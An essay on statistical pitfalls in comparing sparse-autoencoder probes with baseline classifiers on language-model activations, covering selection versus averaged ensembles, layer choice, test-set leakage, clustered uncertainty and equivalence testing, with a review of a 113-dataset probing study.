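expected loss = d · Φ(−d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With d = s = 0.02, the probability of a wrong pick is Φ(−0.707), or 24%, and the expected loss is about 0.005.

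Noise of 0.02 is realistic, since it is roughly what to expect for an AUC of 0.9 measured on 205 validation examples, a fifth of the study's largest training set of 1,024. With only 32 labelled examples, the noise would be nearly 0.06, and a method worse by 0.02 would win about 40% of the time.

Whatever d is, the expected loss from adding one inferior method is at most about 0.24s, because the practitioner rarely picks a much worse method and loses little by picking a slightly worse one. For s = 0.02, an expected loss of 0.005 is therefore close to the maximum.

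The same formula shows that when the new method is truly better by 0.02, the practitioner picks it 76% of the time and gains 0.015 on average. A method that is better by 0.02 on some tasks and worse by 0.02 on the others therefore raises the toolkit's average if it is better on more than 24% of the tasks. In a head-to-head comparison, it would have to be better on more than half.

The errors are not usually independent, because all methods are scored on the same validation examples. If these happen to be easy, every score goes up. With a correlation of r between the errors,

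P(wrong pick) = Φ(−d / (s√(2(1 − r))))

Adding several versions of the new method has the opposite effect, because each version could score well by chance. The next table compares one baseline with one or six added versions, each truly 0.02 worse than the baseline, with s = 0.02. For six versions, r is the correlation between any two of the seven scores.

| Added versions | Correlation r | Probability of a wrong pick | Expected loss |
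|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 0 | 59% | 0.012 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 6% | 0.001 |

Having more good baselines protects against this. If P contained five equally good baselines instead of one, and their errors were independent, the luckiest of the six versions would have to beat the luckiest of the five baselines, and the 59% would fall to 17%.

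Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding a batch of SAE probes may put SAEs at a disadvantage, but they argue that a practitioner with access to SAEs would have the same difficulty. That is fair, though such a practitioner could also decide in advance to try only the SAE probe that had worked best on other datasets. Reporting the gain for the batch and for one such probe would show how much the extra versions reduce the gain. Selection errors don't explain the study's negative results, however, because SAE probes also did worse when they compared the best test scores directly.

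Another study shows a small error of this kind. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. They chose attention pooling because it had the highest average AUC on their development data, but a different pooling rule did slightly better on the test data.

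### Selecting a method or combining predictions

Kantamneni and colleagues report in their abstract that they could not design "ensemble methods combining SAEs with baselines" that consistently beat ensembles of baselines alone. Their procedure is a selection ensemble, which picks one method for each dataset and discards the others. Readers could easily mistake it for a combined ensemble, in which every member scores each example and the final score is an average or another function of the members' scores.

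The distinction matters because two methods can be equally good and still make different mistakes. Suppose each method's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for negative examples and around δ for positive ones. The difference between a random positive and a random negative score has mean δ and variance 2, so

AUC = Φ(δ/√2)

An AUC of 0.90 requires δ/√2 = 1.28. Now average the scores of two such methods. The distance between the class means is still δ, but if the two methods' noise has correlation r, the variance within each class falls from 1 to (1 + r)/2. The AUC of the average is

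Φ((δ/√2) · √(2/(1 + r)))

With r = 0.5, this is Φ(1.48), or about 0.93. Choosing between the methods gains nothing here, because each alone gives 0.90. With r = 0.9, averaging gives only 0.906.

Averaging can help even when one method is worse than the other. If the second method has an AUC of 0.85 and r is again 0.5, the average reaches 0.91, although a practitioner choosing a single method would normally discard the second one. If the second method's AUC is only 0.70, the average falls to 0.85, which is worse than the first method alone.

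An SAE probe that never outperforms the baselines could therefore still be useful in combination with a linear probe. But averaging two baselines could also improve performance. Suppose two baselines each have an AUC of 0.90 and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. Their average has an AUC of 0.912. If an SAE probe with an AUC of 0.90 has a noise correlation of only 0.5 with the first baseline, the average of those two has an AUC of 0.930. This is 0.03 higher than a single baseline, but averaging the two baselines provides more than a third of that gain without an SAE.

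The control must therefore be an ensemble of baselines with the same number of members and similar compute. The number of members matters because adding almost any competent method helps. If r = 0.5 for every pair, combining three methods with AUCs of 0.90 gives an AUC of 0.942. A probe on 128 latents from Gemma Scope can skip the other latents at inference, but it still needs 128 dot products with the activation, compared with one for a linear probe. The SAE also has to be trained unless a suitable one already exists.

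A direct test would be simple to add to the original study. For each dataset, researchers would use validation scores to choose the two best baselines and the best SAE probe, then put their prediction scores on a common scale. They would compare the averaged predictions of the two baselines with those of the best baseline and the SAE probe. To make the comparison fair, they should also try pairs of baselines whose mistakes differ more, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

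### Studies that combine predictions

The closest example of such a control comes from safeguards for chatbots. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to detect harmful exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. They used a linear probe on the protected model's activations and two separate small language models of different sizes, fine-tuned as classifiers. They took a weighted average of each pair's scores and set every system to flag the same small share of ordinary conversations.

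The probe combined with the small classifier missed the fewest harmful exchanges and did substantially better than either alone. Combining the two language-model classifiers improved results only modestly, even though this pair took more compute to run. The probe's and small classifier's rankings of the exchanges were also less correlated than the two classifiers' rankings. This fits the calculation above, in which averaging helps more when the correlation is lower.

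The control is imperfect because the probe alone was better than the smallest classifier, so some of the advantage may come from the probe's strength rather than its different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues also chose each pair's weight on the test data, but this probably made little difference to the winning pair, because equal weights were nearly optimal for it.

McKenzie and colleagues combined probes with language models in a way that takes less compute. They ranked all conversations by the probe's score and had a language model score only the k% closest to the median. For those conversations, they averaged the two scores; for the rest, they kept the probe's score.

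Combining the probe and the language model worked better than using either alone with the same amount of compute, even when the language model was small and did worse than the probe. The researchers take this as evidence that the methods make different mistakes. But comparing a pair with its own members doesn't show how much two probes or two language models would have gained from being combined. Their rule for choosing uncertain cases also suits their test data, half of which were high-stakes. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the conversations near the median would mostly be obvious negatives.

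*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a related method, which uses the probe's score when it is extreme and defers to a language model otherwise. Deferring about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. A selection ensemble would miss this benefit too, because it must use one method for every example in a dataset.

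Combining methods does not always help. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whether a passage contained, for example, harassment, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the question. They then gave a second classifier both the probe's score and the difference between the model's own scores for "Yes" and "No". This classifier roughly matched the better of the two but did not substantially exceed it. This may be because both inputs come from the same model reading the same question, so their errors could be highly correlated.

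Tillman and Mossing also tried SAE probes on activations from the prompted model. This combines the two techniques in a single classifier rather than combining the predictions of two classifiers. On harassment, the strongest version did about as well as an ordinary SAE probe with max-pooling and no prompt. This result doesn't show how well averaging the scores of an SAE probe and a prompted probe would have worked.

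Work on forecasting suggests that a learned combination is more likely to fail when the methods it combines differ widely in quality. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) uses 50 datasets to test a system that learns how to weight several forecasting methods, which are themselves ensembles. On 39 datasets, most of the methods came within 20% of the best one, and the combination usually ranked first or second. On the other 11, where the methods differed widely in quality, it tended to do worse. The paper suggests that this was because there was too little validation data for learning the weights. One method did poorly on average on its own but often received weight because it was excellent on particular datasets, much like method B in the example at the start of this section.

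These studies show that combining different kinds of classifier can bring gains that choosing only one would miss. But none of them combines the predictions of an SAE probe with those of a baseline and compares the result with an equally large ensemble of baselines. It is also unclear whether SAE probes differ enough from linear probes on the same activations to produce such gains. Both use the same vector as input, so pairing a probe with a separate language model is more promising.

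### When validation data mislead

The toolkit comparison requires validation scores to predict test scores. Kantamneni and colleagues studied four difficult settings and used the full design in only two, scarce data and imbalanced classes. In the other two, wrong labels and out-of-distribution test data, they judged that the validation data did not represent the test data.

In the experiments with wrong labels, they flipped up to half of the training and validation labels but left the test labels correct. If a fraction f of the validation labels is flipped at random and the classes are balanced, the expected AUC becomes

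AUC_noisy = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(AUC − 0.5)

With f = 0.3, a true AUC of 0.90 appears as 0.660 and one of 0.88 as 0.652. The better method still leads on average, but the gap shrinks from 0.020 to 0.008. Even if the noise stayed at 0.02, the probability of picking the wrong method would rise from 24% to 39%. With f = 0.5, the pick is random. Random errors therefore make the choice less reliable without favouring either method. Systematic errors can be worse. If annotators label every rude text as hate speech, validation scores will favour the classifier that best reproduces their mistake.

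Out-of-distribution test data can also reverse the ranking. A classifier that relies on question marks may score 0.99 on validation data and 0.70 on data from a new source, while another scores 0.95 and 0.85. Collecting more validation data from the original source would only make the practitioner more confident in the first classifier, which does worse on the new source.

In both settings, Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. For the setting with wrong labels, they argued that a practitioner would use whatever had worked best elsewhere instead of trusting corrupted scores. The direct comparison is a sensible substitute, but it only shows which of the two methods performs better. It cannot show whether a practitioner with some trustworthy validation data would gain from having SAE probes.

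A small set of correctly labelled examples from the target source would make the toolkit comparison possible again. McKenzie and colleagues had development examples for four of their six realistic test datasets. With 100 such examples, an AUC near 0.9 has noise of about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a reversal like the one above but not a gap of 0.01.

Sometimes there are too few examples to set any aside for validation. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with as few as one positive example. Holding that example out would have left none to train on, so they fixed the settings beforehand for their main results. Kantamneni and colleagues had the same problem in their smallest training sets, which had two or three examples. There they chose settings by AUC on the training data, which a flexible method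 can easily push to 1. At that size, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the default choices and the tie-breaking rule.

### One layer for every method

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for every task because it suited the baselines. When they repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, they chose layer 16 in the same way. Each SAE is trained on one layer, so the choice of layer also determined which SAEs they could compare with the baselines.

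The reader who objected to this in the discussion of the post by Subhash and Josh imagined a perfect SAE, with one latent for every concept the model represents at a given layer. If the model represents the relevant concept at layer 10 and has mixed it with other information by layer 20, even a perfect SAE at layer 20 has no suitable latent, whereas a linear probe can still combine weak signals. An invented set of AUCs for one task shows how this could change the result:

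| Layer | Best baseline | Best SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

At layer 20, adding SAE probes to the toolkit does not improve performance. When validation data is used to choose among all three layers, the baselines still score 0.90, while the toolkit with SAE probes scores 0.93.

In the reader's proposed repair, P contains each baseline at each of a range of layers, P′ adds each SAE probe at the same layers, and the choice among all of them is based on validation AUC. The baselines benefit too, because layer 20 was their best layer only on average. The repair could therefore increase or reduce the gain from SAEs, and only running it would show which.

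Other papers also commonly use a fixed layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 20 for their Gemma experiments because it had worked best for the earlier baselines, a choice that might disadvantage SAE probes. They list the use of a single layer as a limitation and plan to test others, since nobody knows in advance which layer best represents a concept. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation with an early version of their probe. Tillman and Mossing chose a layer three quarters of the way through the model after testing linear probes at several depths.

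The repair adds candidates, which gives more chances for a lucky validation score. With 12 layers, five baselines become 60 candidates and six SAE probes become 72. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so candidates from them should make correlated errors, and the risk of a lucky score should be smaller than it would be with that many independent candidates.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by having to choose a layer. It ran probes at 12 evenly spaced layers and split the data into three parts, scoring each part at the layer with the best accuracy on the other two. The resulting score was only 0.001 to 0.019 below the highest accuracy at any layer, depending on the task. Since luck inflates that highest accuracy, the real loss was probably even smaller.

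The difference was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In nine of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed better than the model's output, but the layer chosen on validation data was worse than the output by more than 0.01.

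Still, choosing based on the data seems better than following a fixed rule. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares several ways of choosing layers for probes that detect false statements by language models. Cross-validation was the only one that consistently matched or beat the best single layer chosen with hindsight.

Researchers without the resources to test every layer could first repeat the comparison at the layer where SAE probes do best on average. If SAE probes still add nothing there, the choice of layer is unlikely to be the main reason. Researchers could also choose each method's layer based on its results on all the other datasets, which avoids adding dozens of candidates for each task.

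Using more layers would not address the rest of the reader's objection. A model may not represent some properties, such as whether one sentence follows from another, linearly at any layer. Other properties may consist of so many separate concepts that a probe on 16 or 128 latents would miss most of them. In both cases a perfect SAE could lose to a linear probe, and the toolkit comparison would correctly show that a practitioner gains nothing from the SAE on that task.

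## Test-set leakage, repeated runs and uncertainty across datasets

A toolkit comparison uses validation data to choose between methods, but researchers first decide which SAEs to include, how many latents k a probe uses and which layer it reads. In steering studies, they also choose the steering strength α. If test scores influence any of these choices, information about the test data leaks into the method, and its final score will tend to be too high.

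### When a leak matters

Kantamneni and colleagues admit to a leak of this kind in an appendix. They trained probes on all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 at a range of k values and averaged the test AUCs over all datasets. Probes did better with a higher L0 and a larger k, while width hardly mattered. They used these results to choose their six main SAE probes, taking the highest L0 at each width and including k = 128 for performance. They defend this by saying that they relied only on trends over many datasets, similar to rules of thumb they might give a future practitioner for building SAE probes.

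Averaging over datasets greatly reduces the inflation. In the earlier example of ten equally good SAE probes, with independent noise of 0.02 in each test AUC, picking the best one on a single dataset inflated its score by 0.031. If researchers pick the setting with the highest mean AUC over 113 datasets, the noise in that mean is 0.02/√113, or 0.0019, and the inflation is about 0.003. With five datasets, the inflation would be 0.014.

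The defence therefore holds when researchers make one choice for all datasets, have many datasets, and claim a difference much larger than the possible inflation. It would not justify a claimed gain of 0.003. The defence is also stronger when researchers base their choice on a broad trend instead of the highest score. For the SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues plotted in detail, scores kept rising up to k = 512 on almost every dataset, so they did not simply pick the highest-scoring k.

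Choosing k and L0 by test score favoured the SAE probes, but they still lost, so removing this leak would only strengthen the negative result. The choice of layer 20, however, favoured the baselines.

Researchers can avoid the problem by tuning on separate data. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds a loss term meant to keep information available to linear predictors when an SAE compresses an activation. Deshpande tuned the term's weight on one range of text, using a rule fixed in advance that selected the smallest weight that reduced the distortion of linear predictions by at least 10% and kept the reconstruction error within 1% of an ordinary SAE's. Deshpande then froze the weight, trained three new pairs of SAEs and scored them on a different range of text.

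### Datasets as the unit of analysis

The 113 test sets of Kantamneni and colleagues contain about 220,000 examples. An interval that treated these as independent observations would be very narrow, but it would only show how much the result might change with new examples from the same 113 tasks. It could understate the uncertainty for a practitioner with a new task, because SAE probes may suit some tasks better than others.

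Let τ be the standard deviation of the true difference between two methods from one dataset to another, and s the noise that the limited number of test examples adds to each measured difference. With n independent datasets, the standard error of the mean difference is

√((τ² + s²)/n)

More test examples reduce the sampling error within each dataset (s) but not the variation between datasets (τ). With τ = 0.02, s = 0.005 and n = 113 datasets, the standard error of the mean is 0.0019. Ignoring τ would give a standard error of 0.0005 and a confidence interval about a quarter as wide as it should be.

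Researchers should also subtract one method's score from the other's on each dataset before calculating anything else, because some datasets are much harder than others. The following numbers are invented.

| Dataset | Baseline AUC | SAE probe AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

The mean difference is −0.0125. Its standard error is 0.005 when calculated from the four differences, but 0.12 when calculated as if the two columns were unrelated samples. The larger figure mostly reflects the gap between easy and hard datasets, which affects both methods equally.

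### Related datasets count for less

The standard error above assumes independent datasets, but 21 of the 113 tasks involve detecting a particular two-word phrase in a text, such as "living room" or "credit card". Three others involve determining whether a place in New York is in Manhattan, Brooklyn or the Bronx. If SAE probes do well on one task in such a group, they will probably do well on the rest.

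Suppose n datasets fall into groups of m, and the differences between the methods have a correlation of r within each group. The datasets are then worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For 113 tasks in groups of 5 with a correlation of 0.5, this is 113/3, or about 38. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, so an interval of ±0.004 becomes one of about ±0.007.

Correlation between tasks reduces the effective number of tasks most in large groups. With the same correlation, the 21 phrase tasks count as 21/11, or about two, independent tasks, although they make up 19% of a simple average over all 113. They are also very easy. Kantamneni and colleagues included seven of them in their multi-token experiment and report AUCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for logistic regression on the last token. Such tasks leave almost no room for a gain and pull the average difference towards zero.

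A common remedy is the cluster bootstrap. Researchers draw whole groups at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original data, so some groups appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the mean difference, repeat the whole process thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each group must keep all its members and every method's scores on them. For example, *SPARC* (2026) draws each image together with its captions, regions and altered versions, and compares conditions within the same draw.

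The same rule applies to steering, where experimenters often generate many answers to each prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) kept only the overall rate for some sets of 670 answers, so it could not resample the prompts. It instead calculated the interval as if there were 52 answers, one per prompt. This is the most cautious case of the formula, r = 1, and it makes the interval about 3.6 times as wide as treating all 670 answers as independent would.

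Researchers also have to decide what to hold fixed when they resample. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) resamples whole proteins but keeps the same thresholds and latents, because choosing new ones each time would mix selection noise with sampling uncertainty. The resulting interval shows how a finished classifier might score on other proteins. If researchers had chosen the classifier for its score on the proteins used for resampling, the whole interval would be too high.

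The cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of system prompts that assign a model a profession, calls it unstable with fewer than eight groups. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) obtained narrow intervals from only five datasets and warns that they are not evidence of a large effective sample. The five datasets gave similar results, but this does not show what a sixth would give. The paper gives more weight to whether its result holds when each dataset is left out in turn.

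### What different seeds measure

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed produces partly different latents. Fitting a probe can also involve chance, for example in how the labelled examples are split. Refitting the probe with ten seeds on one SAE measures only the variation that comes from fitting the probe. To learn whether an SAE design is better, researchers must train several SAEs of that design with different seeds.

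*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) points out that a 95% bootstrap interval from three training runs is the range from the lowest result to the highest. A bootstrap resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of containing only the lowest run, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. All three runs fall on the same side of the true median in 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of cases, so this nominal 95% interval contains the median only 75% of the time.

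### Two protocols from 2026

Deshpande tested whether the new loss term concentrates concepts in fewer latents. The test used one pair of SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M, one trained with the term and one without, and probes with up to five latents on 113 tasks. The analysis had these steps:

1. Sort the 113 tasks into 60 families.
2. Fit every probe with ten seeds and average the scores within each task.
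3. Calculate the mean difference in AUC, giving every family equal weight.
4. Resample the 60 families 10,000 times to get an interval.
5. Treat any missing or extra score as a failure of the whole run.

The last step prevents researchers from dropping tasks on which a method crashed without reporting it, which could bias the results in that method's favour. For answers scored as right or wrong, *Scientific Agents* offers a gentler alternative, which is to fill every gap first with the best possible value and then with the worst, and report both results.

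With five latents, the new SAE scored 0.0039 lower than the ordinary one, with a 95% interval from 0.0012 to 0.0069 lower. The mean difference was negative for all ten probe seeds, but all ten measurements used the same two SAEs, so Deshpande treats the pair as a single replication. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the tasks but not about SAE training.

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested BeFOND, their method for finding the active latents by repeated calculation instead of a single pass through an encoder. To account for variation between training runs, they trained BeFOND with three seeds and each competing design with five. They averaged the results over 113 probing tasks, weighting each task equally. For the competitors, they narrowed down L0 in a separate pilot run, then reported whichever of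 two values had the better mean accuracy. Choosing the value this way is a small leak, but it favours the competitors, so it cannot explain BeFOND's lead.

With 524,000 latents, a single BeFOND latent reached an accuracy of 0.789 ± 0.002, compared with 0.774 ± 0.002 for the best competitor, where ± is the standard deviation over training seeds. Counting only the variation between seeds, the 95% interval for the lead of 0.015 is about ±0.004. If the lead also varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the tasks give as much information as 38 independent ones, the interval for the average lead on new kinds of tasks would be ±0.016, which includes zero. The real variation between tasks could be smaller, but it can't be calculated from the averages in the results table.

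The two protocols complement each other, and a combined version would train several SAEs of each design, average the results over seeds within each task, and then resample families of tasks. Resampling the trained SAEs as well would include uncertainty from both the training seeds and the choice of tasks, although three or five SAEs would still be a small sample.

### Mean difference and win rate

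A mean difference measures how much a method gains or loses on average, and a win rate measures how often it beats the baseline. The two can give opposite rankings, as in this invented example with ten datasets.

| Method | Wins | Losses | Win rate | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, each by 0.002 | 3, each by 0.040 | 70% | −0.011 |
| B | 2, each by 0.100 | 8, each by 0.010 | 20% | +0.012 |

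Someone who must use one method everywhere would do better with method B than with the baseline, even though B usually loses. Method A is a poor choice despite its win rate. Win rate and mean difference also disagree in Deshpande's results, though less sharply. The new SAE was ahead in 29 of the 60 families, but the interval for its mean difference was entirely below zero, so its losses must have been larger on average than its wins.

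Win rates are especially misleading when scores are close to the maximum, because a lead of 0.0001 counts as a full win. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting differences below a threshold, such as 0.005, as ties. Win rates are also less precise than they look. Pooled SAE probes won on 4 of 46 datasets (8.7%), but the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 3% to 20% even if the datasets were independent.

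One extreme dataset can determine the mean. In a toolkit comparison, the mean depends only on the datasets where the new method is selected, which were 14 of the 113 when data were plentiful and balanced. It is therefore best to publish the difference for every dataset alongside both summaries.

### No significant gain and no gain

A result that is not significant may only mean that the study was too small. The smallest true gain that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% level is approximately

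smallest detectable gain = 2.8σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured differences and n is the number of independent datasets. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

| Independent datasets | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| 38 | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| 113 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

The figures for eight datasets are slightly optimistic because the formula assumes a larger sample. Kantamneni and colleagues used eight datasets for their out-of-distribution test. Their trend across eight SAE architectures was also limited by its small sample, since a correlation across eight points must exceed about 0.71 to be significant in a standard test.

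For comparison, Deshpande's interval implies a σ of about 0.011 between families, and so a smallest detectable difference of about 0.004. The two SAEs in that study were very similar, so σ would probably be larger in a comparison of SAE probes with other kinds of classifier.

To show that a gain is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They conclude that the methods are equivalent if the 90% interval for the mean difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. A 90% interval is correct here because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. With a margin of 0.01, two studies that estimate the same gain can justify different conclusions:

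| Study | Estimated gain | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.002 | −0.001 to 0.005 | Equivalent |
| B | 0.002 | 0.008 | −0.011 to 0.015 | Undecided |

Neither gain is statistically significant, but only study A justifies telling practitioners that any gain would be too small to matter. If the methods really are equally good, a study with σ = 0.02 needs about 35 independent datasets for an 80% chance of passing this test, and one with σ = 0.05 needs about 214. A collection equivalent to 38 independent datasets would be just large enough at σ = 0.02 but far too small at σ = 0.05.

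A noninferiority test checks only that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin. Deshpande used one to compare how far GPT-2's output probabilities shifted when reconstructions from new and ordinary SAEs replaced its activations. The margin, set in advance, allowed the new SAEs to cause a shift up to 1.01 times as large as the ordinary SAEs did. The new SAEs passed in all three pairs, with the upper end of the interval for this ratio below 1 each time.

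A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Deshpande's probing result of −0.0039 was significantly below zero, but its whole interval lies within ±0.01. If that margin had been chosen beforehand, the two SAEs would have counted as equivalent for probing.

### Many comparisons and chosen subsets

At the 5% significance level, a test of a useless method has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who run several tests therefore need a stricter threshold.

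*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses three measures to compare GPT-5 with a model that writes descriptions of SAE latents. The p-values are 0.0014, 0.0464 and 0.0584, and the paper counts the first two gains over GPT-5 as significant. Only the first remains significant under Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Here the second comparison fails because 0.0464 is above 0.025. The other two gains may still be real, since all three differences were positive. The tests also resampled latents from a single layer of one model, so they cannot show whether the gains extend to other SAEs.

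Choosing a measure after seeing the results has the same effect as running extra tests. With 16,000 latents, a single BeFOND latent had higher accuracy than the best competitor, 0.771 against 0.768, but lower AUC than the BatchTopK design, 0.781 against 0.798. Vafaii and colleagues report both measures, so readers can see that the winner depends on which one is used.

Selecting results by test score is most tempting with subsets of datasets. Suppose SAE probes truly score 0.01 below the baseline on every one of 113 datasets, and each measured difference has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. SAE probes will still score higher on about 35 datasets, by an average of 0.013. Someone could then find a feature those 35 share and conclude that SAEs help with, for example, questions about places. On new test examples from the same 35 datasets, the average difference would fall to about −0.01.

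Readers could find such patterns in many places in Kantamneni and colleagues' results, which cover 20 training-set sizes, 19 class ratios and 11 levels of label noise, for a total of more than 5,000 combinations of condition and dataset. When they repeated their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, they also noticed a few datasets where SAE probes did unusually well, which they had not seen with Gemma. These are reasonable candidates for further study, but they shouldn't count as successes until they hold up on data that wasn't used to find them.

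New test examples from the same datasets can show whether a gain was luck, but to claim that SAEs help with a whole type of task, researchers need new datasets of that type, with the SAE, k, layer and measure fixed beforehand. If new datasets are hard to obtain, they can set aside half of the dataset families at the start, search for patterns in the other half, and test the best candidates once on the families they set aside. They should divide families instead of single tasks, because otherwise tasks from the same family, such as "living room" and "credit card", could end up in different halves, and the final test would mostly repeat the search.

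## What the comparison found on 113 probing datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers in a paper presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They knew of only two studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. Each success they knew of involved a single example, and the baselines varied in strength. They therefore collected 113 datasets and looked for conditions in which SAE probes might have an advantage.

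### The datasets and classifiers

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether Jimmy Butler is a basketball player, whether "asexual" is the right answer to a question about binary fission, or whether a piece of code is written in Python. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. The researchers cut longer texts from the beginning, which kept the last token, where they read the activation.

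The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where an activation has about 3,500 entries. Each of the five baseline classifiers had ten settings. For logistic regression, the settings were strengths of the penalty on large weights, and for regression on principal components, they were numbers of components, up to 100. The SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents. Kantamneni and colleagues chose 16 because such probes are easy to interpret and might overfit less, and 128 because it gave higher scores.

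The researchers repeated most of the experiments at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE that had 128 thousand latents and an L0 of 55. SAE probes again added nothing on average. This test is weaker than the one on Gemma, where SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes and they could choose one with an L0 of 193.

### Why SAEs might help when data are poor

An SAE loses some of the information in an activation, so the researchers did not expect probes trained on its latents to beat the baselines when data were plentiful and balanced. They hoped that a small set of meaningful latents would make up for this loss when training data were scarce or unreliable.

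A geometric argument supports this hope. A linear classifier with d inputs and a constant can fit any labels on d + 1 examples, unless the examples are arranged in an unusual way. With 3,500 inputs, logistic regression could fit 1,024 random labels perfectly. With 16 inputs, it is only guaranteed to fit 17. In an earlier post about the project, Subhash and Josh gave the example of a latent for grammatical text. A probe that depends mostly on that latent has few other ways to fit the wrong labels.

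However, the baselines have similar protection against overfitting. A strong penalty stops logistic regression from fitting every label, and regression on principal components also has few inputs. Selecting latents from a large dictionary brings back some of that risk. With three training texts in each class, an irrelevant latent that is active on a random half of all texts has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the classes perfectly. An SAE with many such latents will probably have one that does so by luck.

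### Results in the five conditions

The researchers used the toolkit comparison in three conditions and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in the other two.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: 1,024 training examples, or as many as the dataset had | Toolkit | Picked on 14 of 113 tasks; slight decrease on average |
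| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Toolkit | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Toolkit | No meaningful average gain at any share |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped labels, from 0 to 50% | Direct | No meaningful average gain at any share |
| Changed test inputs | Eight datasets, with 300 changed test examples each | Direct | Often worse than logistic regression |

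In the standard condition, logistic regression on the raw activation was most often the best method. On a few datasets, the SAE probes' score jumped at a particular k, which suggests that one newly added latent carried much of the relevant information.

With scarce or imbalanced data, the toolkit picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but they were no better on average when it did. With very small training sets, many of these picks came from the rule that broke ties in favour of SAE probes. With imbalanced data, the toolkit picked them more often when one class was very rare.

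The imbalanced test sets had the same share of positive examples as the training sets. The experiment therefore covers practitioners who look for something rare and train on data where it is equally rare, but not those who have few positive examples to train on and will meet a much higher share in use.

In the experiments with wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression with a probe on 128 latents from their narrowest SAE. The SAE probe scored higher on many individual datasets but, contrary to the researchers' hopes, did poorly as the share of wrong labels rose. Results at the most extreme noise level are of little use for judging either method, because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information in them.

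The eight datasets with changed test inputs were of three kinds:

- For the tasks on grammar and logical entailment, the researchers used existing test sets designed as extreme versions of the originals.
- For three tasks about phrases in a text, "living room", "social security" and "control group", they translated the texts into another language.
- For three tasks about historical figures, they altered the names or used cartoon characters instead.

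The SAE in this experiment had 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114. The researchers chose it because Neuronpedia, a public website, had descriptions of its latents. An SAE of the same width with an L0 of 193 was also available and might have done somewhat better. The three translated datasets probably share a single cause of failure, so the eight datasets provide less evidence than eight unrelated ones would.

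### The "living room" latent

One of the translated tasks was to recognise whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, described as detecting mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on texts translated into French.

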